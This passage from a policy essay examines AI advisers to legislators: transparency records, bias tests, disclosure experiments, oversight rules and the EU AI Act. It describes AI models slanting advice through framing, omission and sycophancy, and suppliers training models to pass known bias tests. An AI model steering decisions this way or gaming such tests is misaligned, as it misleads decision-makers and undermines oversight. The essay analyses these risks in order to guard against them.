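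The Parlex record is more useful for detecting what the tool leaves out. It shows that the tool's debates start in 2020 and its written questions in 2014. An official who uses it to find objections to a new bill will miss a debate from 2015, even if the same objections defeated a similar bill that year. The model may also receive information about the user's role, which matters because models adapt to the person asking. However, the record omits the full instructions, so outsiders cannot see how the model is supposed to use that information.

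Publishing the system's instructions would help outsiders spot an order to favour one side, if the text is complete and has a date and version number. xAI's published history of Grok's instructions was incomplete because it was missing a line. Even complete instructions do not show what a model learned in training.

Knowing an adviser's rule does not make his advice good, either. In the earlier example of 100 schemes, the minister knew the rule and gained nothing from the reports, but a secret change to the rule left her worse off than she would have been with no adviser. Publishing instructions is therefore most valuable as protection against secret changes.

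According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the government evaluated in March 2026 how well its records increase public understanding of these tools and trust in them. Higher trust is a doubtful measure of success, because a record showing that nobody has tested an adviser for political bias should make an attentive reader trust that adviser less.

### Testing for even-handedness

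Published test results can reveal a political bias that nobody wrote into a model's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both described such tests in late 2025. Anthropic gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it, and compares how well it helps with each. OpenAI asks a model about each topic in both neutral and politically loaded words, then looks for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage. Both companies use models to grade the answers, and each chose what to count as bias in its own products. Anthropic released its test so that others could run it.

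A model can pass a test of equal treatment and still limit which options legislators consider. If its case for a bypass and its case for a rail line both leave out buses, the two answers match, so the test doesn't detect the omission. An average score can also hide bias. A model that leans ten points left on tax and ten points right on policing averages zero, but neither the treasury nor the interior ministry gets neutral advice.

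The results also apply only to the product as the company set it up. A ministry adds its own instructions and documents, and requests from the minister's office reveal the minister's party. The ministry would need to test that whole system, and could publish how often the conclusion changed when only the party in the request changed. Figures for each subject and model version would be more useful than one overall score. Opposition parties could contribute questions, since they have the strongest motive to find a bias. Some of those questions would have to stay secret until after the test, because a supplier that knew them could train its model to pass.

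Governments can require such tests as a condition of sale. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the United States would make suppliers measure political bias in AI they sell to the federal government. That gives purchasing staff information they could not get from a few chats, but the choice of test still determines what they learn.

### Do warnings protect the reader?

Disclosure protects a decision only if someone acts on what is disclosed. The experiments on this involve members of the public. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to change each person's mind in a short conversation.

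Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training text favoured the party they opposed. A fourth read the same warning and details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale from 0 to 4) | Cut in persuasion |
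|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had no measurable effect on persuasion, though the estimates do not rule out a reduction of about a sixth. Like the reminder at the foot of a Redbox reply, it gave readers no indication of which way to correct. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned their belief altogether, from 34 to 22 per cent.

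These results are less encouraging than they look. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, using accurate facts in both cases. A disclosure about an adviser can therefore be selective too, and a politician could use one to discredit advice she dislikes. The chatbot was also arguing for the view most economists hold, so the warnings made people less likely to accept a correction. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued harder, but they were often defending the mistaken belief.

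Suppose sound advice moves a minister one step towards the right decision, and slanted advice moves her one step away. A warning that weakens both by 28 per cent helps her only if more than half of the advice is slanted. A warning that identified the claims that need checking would be more useful. For example, an office could tell her that the model's estimate of a bill's cost changed when the request named a different party.

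Telling readers that AI wrote a message may do little to change how much it persuades them. Isabel Gallegos of Stanford University and her colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not measurably change how persuasive the messages were.

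Legislators' staff might respond differently from the participants in these experiments, because an office can require somebody to act on a label. The participants had no such duty and no lawyers to consult. The European Parliament could test this by giving its lawyers amendments with known false citations, labelling half of the amendments as written with AI, and counting how many of the false citations the lawyers find in each half.

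## Which limits on the adviser's role would protect the decision?

Labels and records show people what an AI adviser did, but don't restrict what it can do. Some researchers and organisations would also limit which tasks it may perform, or at what stage of the work. The strictest limits keep AI out of some decisions, and the mildest only require a person to approve the result.

### Keeping AI out of some decisions

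Before changing a policy, such as cutting housing benefit, a government can use language models to simulate how thousands of residents would respond. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) would set three conditions for simulations of groups marginalised by, for example, race, income, immigration status or disability. Such a simulation could play a significant role in policy decisions only if members of the group had helped to produce the data behind it, its makers had checked the results against what members report about their own lives, and the makers had disclosed which differences within the group the model cannot capture.

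Luo and colleagues argue that the usual check on a forecast, comparing it with past data, fails here because the data come from a time when discriminatory policies shaped how people behaved. A simulation could reproduce how immigrants used clinics that treated them badly and still be wrong about how they would use a clinic that treats them well. Once the simulation's figure enters the policy record, later officials may use it as a baseline. The simulation can also make a question about what society owes its poorest members look technical, a framing few legislators have the knowledge to challenge.

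The groups that are hardest to survey are the least likely to meet the rule's conditions, so ministers would decide about undocumented workers with less information, or with an official's guess that nobody has tested either. Less information may sometimes protect the group, though. Luo and colleagues point out that the same simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport them.

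A ban on AI advice is easiest to enforce when somebody has to commission the system, because the contract can be refused. Chatbots are much harder to exclude, because a rule that kept them out of pension policy, for example, would have to cover a minister who asks about pensions on her own phone.

### Summaries without recommendations

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments, proposes less strict limits. When it introduced its guidelines on AI in parliaments, the IPU (2024) recommended small pilot projects with clear benefits and manageable risks. One of the guidelines, *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, suggests that parliaments first try tasks such as summaries and records of debates in a "lab environment", away from their core work. It advises extreme caution about AI in core legislative systems "at this stage".

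A parliament could turn this advice into a rule that AI may summarise but never recommend. The rule would stop a model's recommendation from becoming the default and require staff to weigh the options themselves, but it would do little about framing or selective information. The IPU doesn't draw the line between summarising and recommending, since it also accepts tools that highlight "key findings for decision makers", and choosing those findings can settle which option looks best.

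Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, show how this happens with two possible answers to a question about urban traffic. The first recommends congestion charging as the "most efficient solution", citing a 15 to 25 per cent cut in peak traffic. The second favours public transport because it serves all income levels equally. Both are defensible. Without the words "most efficient solution", the first answer would contain no recommendation, but it would still give a minister an impressive figure for charging and no information about who pays.

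*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a related problem with drafts written by AI models. Senior officials and ministers normally ask how an official reached a conclusion, which brings out the trade-offs. A model's draft may already put one political principle above another, and an official who does not notice cannot explain the choice. The Institute therefore wants officials to check drafts against the elected government's values. Officials would still need to do this if models were banned from making recommendations, and the minister would lose advice that she could at least recognise as advocacy.

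### Aims and options first

A third limit is to have officials decide what they want and identify the options they know of before they consult a model. Helming and Marsh include this limit in a worked example for guidelines that AlgorithmWatch published in August 2026. The first of the guidelines' seven steps is to decide whether a use of a chatbot is in scope. A use is in scope if the output could affect the goal, whose interests matter most, the account of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, or the justification for a recommendation.

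Copying data from documents into a table would normally be out of scope, but doubtful cases count as in scope. Under this test, the remaining steps would apply to nearly everything a minister might ask a chatbot about policy, including Karsten Wildberger's requests for two or three more ideas. They would also apply to a summary of letters from the public, because the summary can change whose interests seem important.

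The second step is to name an owner, who does the work and is accountable for it, and someone else to check it. In the third step, both people learn to look for problems such as sycophancy and the tendency to discount an argument because of who made it.

In the example, Alex, an official in an invented transport department, has to write a brief on congestion. Before opening a chatbot, he uses the department's own files to list the main groups affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to his manager, Morgan. He marks everything he adds after using the chatbot, so Morgan can see how the definition of the problem changed and ask whether Alex or the chatbot changed it. This takes Alex perhaps an hour and is the most direct defence against agenda control in any of the guidelines.

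Experiments have tested a similar rule, under which people record their own answer before they see a machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Designs that made them think first, including one that required an initial answer, reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so busy officials may look for ways round such a rule.

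In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the tool's advice took no longer than the others, but they were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a finding first therefore helps only when the advice is bad. The experiment did not involve politicians or a choice between political aims.

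A list of options avoids part of this problem because officials can keep both versions. Suppose Alex's list and the chatbot's each have a 70 per cent chance of including the best option. If the two are independent, the combined list has a 91 per cent chance of including it, compared with 70 per cent for an official who adopts only the chatbot's list. The gain shrinks if both lists tend to miss the same options.

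The method also gives more weight to what the department already believes, because Alex is new to the subject and works from the department's files. Politicians' attachment to current policy would reinforce this. To counter it, Morgan in the example asks outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's shortlist, so that they can raise what both Alex and the chatbot missed.

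### Several prompts and an opposing brief

The fourth step in Helming and Marsh's guidelines is to challenge the chatbot's answers. Alex and a colleague, Sam, ask the question again for each group on their list and request several ranked solutions with sources. They then ask for criticism of their shortlist from the viewpoints of small businesses and commuters. They also have a chatbot judge the main claims twice, once with the sources named and once, in a separate chat, with the names removed. Analysts check the figures that, if wrong, would change the recommendation.

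This can expose framing, sycophancy and bias against particular sources, but it takes time. With eight groups and three solutions for each, Alex would have 24 claims to check, which would take four hours at ten minutes a claim. A department can spare that time for a transport strategy, but not for every answer to a parliamentary question.

Answers from several prompts, or even several models, may agree for the wrong reason, so Helming and Marsh's guidelines also include methods without AI, such as literature searches and talks with experts. Economic theory likewise suggests that advisers with opposite aims are better than a second adviser who leans the same way.

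An office could go further and give the draft to someone who wants the opposite outcome, with a day to write a reply. Unlike a model instructed to criticise the draft, that person has a motive to find the missing option. But ministers may be unwilling to show an opponent an unannounced plan. A colleague within the department could write the reply instead, with less risk of a leak, though they would probably be less motivated.

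### Does human approval work?

The mildest limit, and the most common in official guidance, is to keep a person in control. The UK Government's AI Playbook for public bodies (2025) requires "meaningful human control at the right stages", including human validation of high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Where a person cannot review an answer in real time, as with some chatbots, the Playbook calls for control at other stages, such as testing before launch. A department can test its own tool before launch, but not an outside chatbot that a minister uses on her phone.

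The IPU distinguishes three forms of oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person mediates every decision. A human "on the loop" can intervene during development and then monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" also considers wider social, legal and ethical effects, sometimes with feedback from the public. The IPU also says parliaments should give a specific person or body the power to withdraw a system that fails their standards.

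An AI adviser always has a human in the loop, because the minister makes the decision. A rule that requires only this therefore changes nothing. The minister can still review a brief carefully and approve it without learning that it left out an option. AlgorithmWatch objects that the Playbook assumes a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed, and that someone who skims a text and approves it has technically complied.

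In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because the reassurance they provide helps governments adopt faulty systems.

Suppose one in ten AI-written briefings leaves out an option that would have changed the minister's decision, and reviewers catch three in ten of these omissions. Of 100 briefings, seven then mislead her instead of ten. But if the approval rule makes the department confident enough to have AI write 200 briefings instead of 100, 14 mislead her. She is worse off unless the briefings that AI replaced were about as bad.

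Green focused mostly on systems that inform decisions about individuals, such as whether to detain a defendant, and his conclusion may be too pessimistic for some kinds of advice. When Dutch civil servants judged three teachers, they rarely followed an algorithm's score if it contradicted the written assessment beside it. However, a reviewer looking for what the advice omits has no such evidence on the page.

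He would replace rules about the individual reviewer with a duty on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would review that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A ministry could produce some of that evidence by removing an important option from each of 50 briefings, mixing them with the ordinary ones sent to the usual reviewers, and counting how many of the 50 the reviewers send back. It would have to correct the altered briefings before any reached the minister.

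Helming and Marsh try to make the individual check more demanding. In their fifth step, the owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted and which other framings the owner considered. In the sixth, the second person reads the record and returns the work if the record shows no real challenge. Managers must allow time for this even under pressure. These steps would catch an approver who never looked, but an owner could still fill in the record convincingly after a superficial check. Helming and Marsh illustrate the procedure with fictional officials and report no trial of it.

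The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) goes a little further than the Playbook. Teams should ask whether a user in the loop has the expertise and information to do the job. They also score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A slanted pension briefing that is very unlikely but would be catastrophic scores 5, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain. Departments may add weights, and would need to if they want rare steering of major decisions to rank above common trivial faults.

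### Keeping the ability to do without the model

A reviewer can only correct a model on a subject she understands. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles, whose initials spell CRAFT, and makes this point part of the first. The last column of the table lists what each principle could do against steering.

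| Principle | What officials should do | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the task, model and data deliberately, and stay able to work without the model | Reduces dependence on a supplier's defaults |
| Rigour | Check claims against original sources and with experts | Catches false figures more easily than omissions |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | Gives somebody a reason to check |
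| Fairness | Ask at each stage whom the model has left out or misrepresented, and find other sources on them | Can restore missing groups and their options |
| Transparency | Disclose where and how they used the model, in more detail when it affected the substance | Helps others find its influence |

Fourie and colleagues treat control as the governing principle, which includes deciding whether to use a model at all. They argue that accountability is possible only once there is control and rigour. This is a useful correction to rules that only make a named person responsible, since she may have no means of checking what she signs. But they leave the procedure to each institution, so an office that adopted CRAFT would still need something like Helming and Marsh's steps for staff to follow in their daily work.

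Fairness is the principle that would help most against agenda control. Fourie and colleagues are mainly concerned with countries and communities that rarely appear in training text, but officials could also ask which policies someone outside the model's usual sources would have proposed. They would have to look beyond the model for the answer, as the principle requires.

According to the Institute for Government, the ability to work without a model will be hard to keep because junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which models now do in seconds. The Institute suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior officials, or finding new ways to teach them, such as apprenticeships with senior officials or time on the front line. It would start by reserving tasks, which is less efficient but easier to introduce, and run trials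 of the alternatives.

Time on the front line also gives officials knowledge that a model may lack. An official who has worked in a hospital may know which targets its managers are gaming, which seldom appears in the text a model learns from. She can then add an option or an objection that the model would not have produced, however it was prompted.

Helming and Marsh's seventh step also concerns learning. A team periodically compares samples of its chatbot-assisted work with the records and looks for repeated faults. In their example, most answers begin with congestion charging, and disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. No single reviewer would have seen this pattern. The team then adds a list of groups to its guidance. The list will need updating, or officials will stop looking for groups that are not on it.

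### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and "remain aware" of this tendency, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. An AI adviser fits that description, but the article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

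Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, has an entry on justice and democratic processes (European Union, 2024). The entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems intended to influence "the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote in one. A vote on a bill is neither an election nor a referendum, so an AI adviser to a parliament does not fall under this entry merely because it influences how members vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* also discusses the provision as a matter of election integrity.

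A system built to influence members of Germany's parliament when they elect the chancellor would fit the wording of the entry, though probably not its purpose. The entry clearly covers a chatbot that tries to persuade citizens before a referendum, but it does not cover a tool that only helps a minister organise her referendum campaign, because the Act excludes systems whose output does not reach voters directly.

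As a result, a system that helps a judge apply a pension law is classed as high-risk, while one that helped parliament write the same law normally isn't, even though its mistakes could affect every pensioner. One defence of this distinction is that legislators debate in public and answer to voters, whereas a defendant cannot vote a judge out. That defence is weaker if neither voters nor legislators can see what the adviser left out.

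Other entries in Annex III cover specific uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A ministry's system for assessing claims can therefore be high-risk, but a chatbot that helps the minister redesign the benefit is not on that ground. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models do not give the minister the oversight that Article 14 describes.

A supplier of a listed system cannot avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, says that only the system's intended purpose counts. Human involvement generally does matter under the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions.

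Protection has been delayed even for the listed uses. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* on the legal blog datalawgy.

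A parliament could adopt Article 14's standard voluntarily, but awareness of automation bias would not be enough. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, such awareness did not reduce errors of omission. Legislators would also need the earlier limits, particularly the list of aims and options, to notice what an adviser had not mentioned.

### The case against tight limits

Every limit discussed so far assumes that the decision-maker can get advice elsewhere. A minister in a large country who puts her chatbot aside can still ask her department, but a backbencher with one assistant, or a member of a small island's parliament, may have only a search engine and whoever offers to help. In a committee motion on AI, the IPU (2026) recognised that many parliaments already lack the capacity to keep up with technological change.

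Lobbyists readily fill the gap. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, and found that legislators relied on these bills more when they had few policy resources of their own. The bills predate chatbots, so his study cannot show that AI advice would reduce lobbyists' influence. But it shows that legislators without enough help tend to accept a finished draft, and a limit on AI could make a lobbyist's draft the only one available.

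AI could equally strengthen lobbyists, who can use it to write more drafts and to publish pages for models to read. A member with no staff is also the least able to notice when an adviser has misled her. A limit that improves the advice, such as prompting the adviser for the strongest objection, helps her more than one that takes the advice away.

Tight limits can also lead staff to hide their use of AI. AlgorithmWatch cites research on public administration which found that staff already use generative AI widely on their own initiative, often without any record. The Institute for Government warns that officials will use models haphazardly, with greater risks, if the civil service does not guide their adoption. For example, if staff in an office used AI 100 times a week and hid ten of those uses, a strict rule might cut the total to 50 but raise the number hidden to 30. AI would then influence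 fewer decisions, but the number that nobody could check would triple.

This is an argument for limits that staff will accept, but it does not justify dropping them. AlgorithmWatch concedes that safeguards add friction to work that is already difficult and often bureaucratic, but considers that friction an integral part of democracy. Its scope test avoids some of the friction by exempting routine tasks. An office could reduce it further by requiring the full seven steps only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and a short list of aims and options for the rest.

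Limits can also shift power between institutions. If a parliament forbids its researchers to use AI for recommendations while ministers use it freely, the government will produce bills and answers faster than members can examine them. The ban would protect members from their own AI adviser but leave them more exposed to the government's. The IPU advises parliaments to ensure equitable access to AI across the institution and to share expertise with one another. A small parliament that cannot afford to test a model could use another parliament's results if both run the same version with similar instructions.
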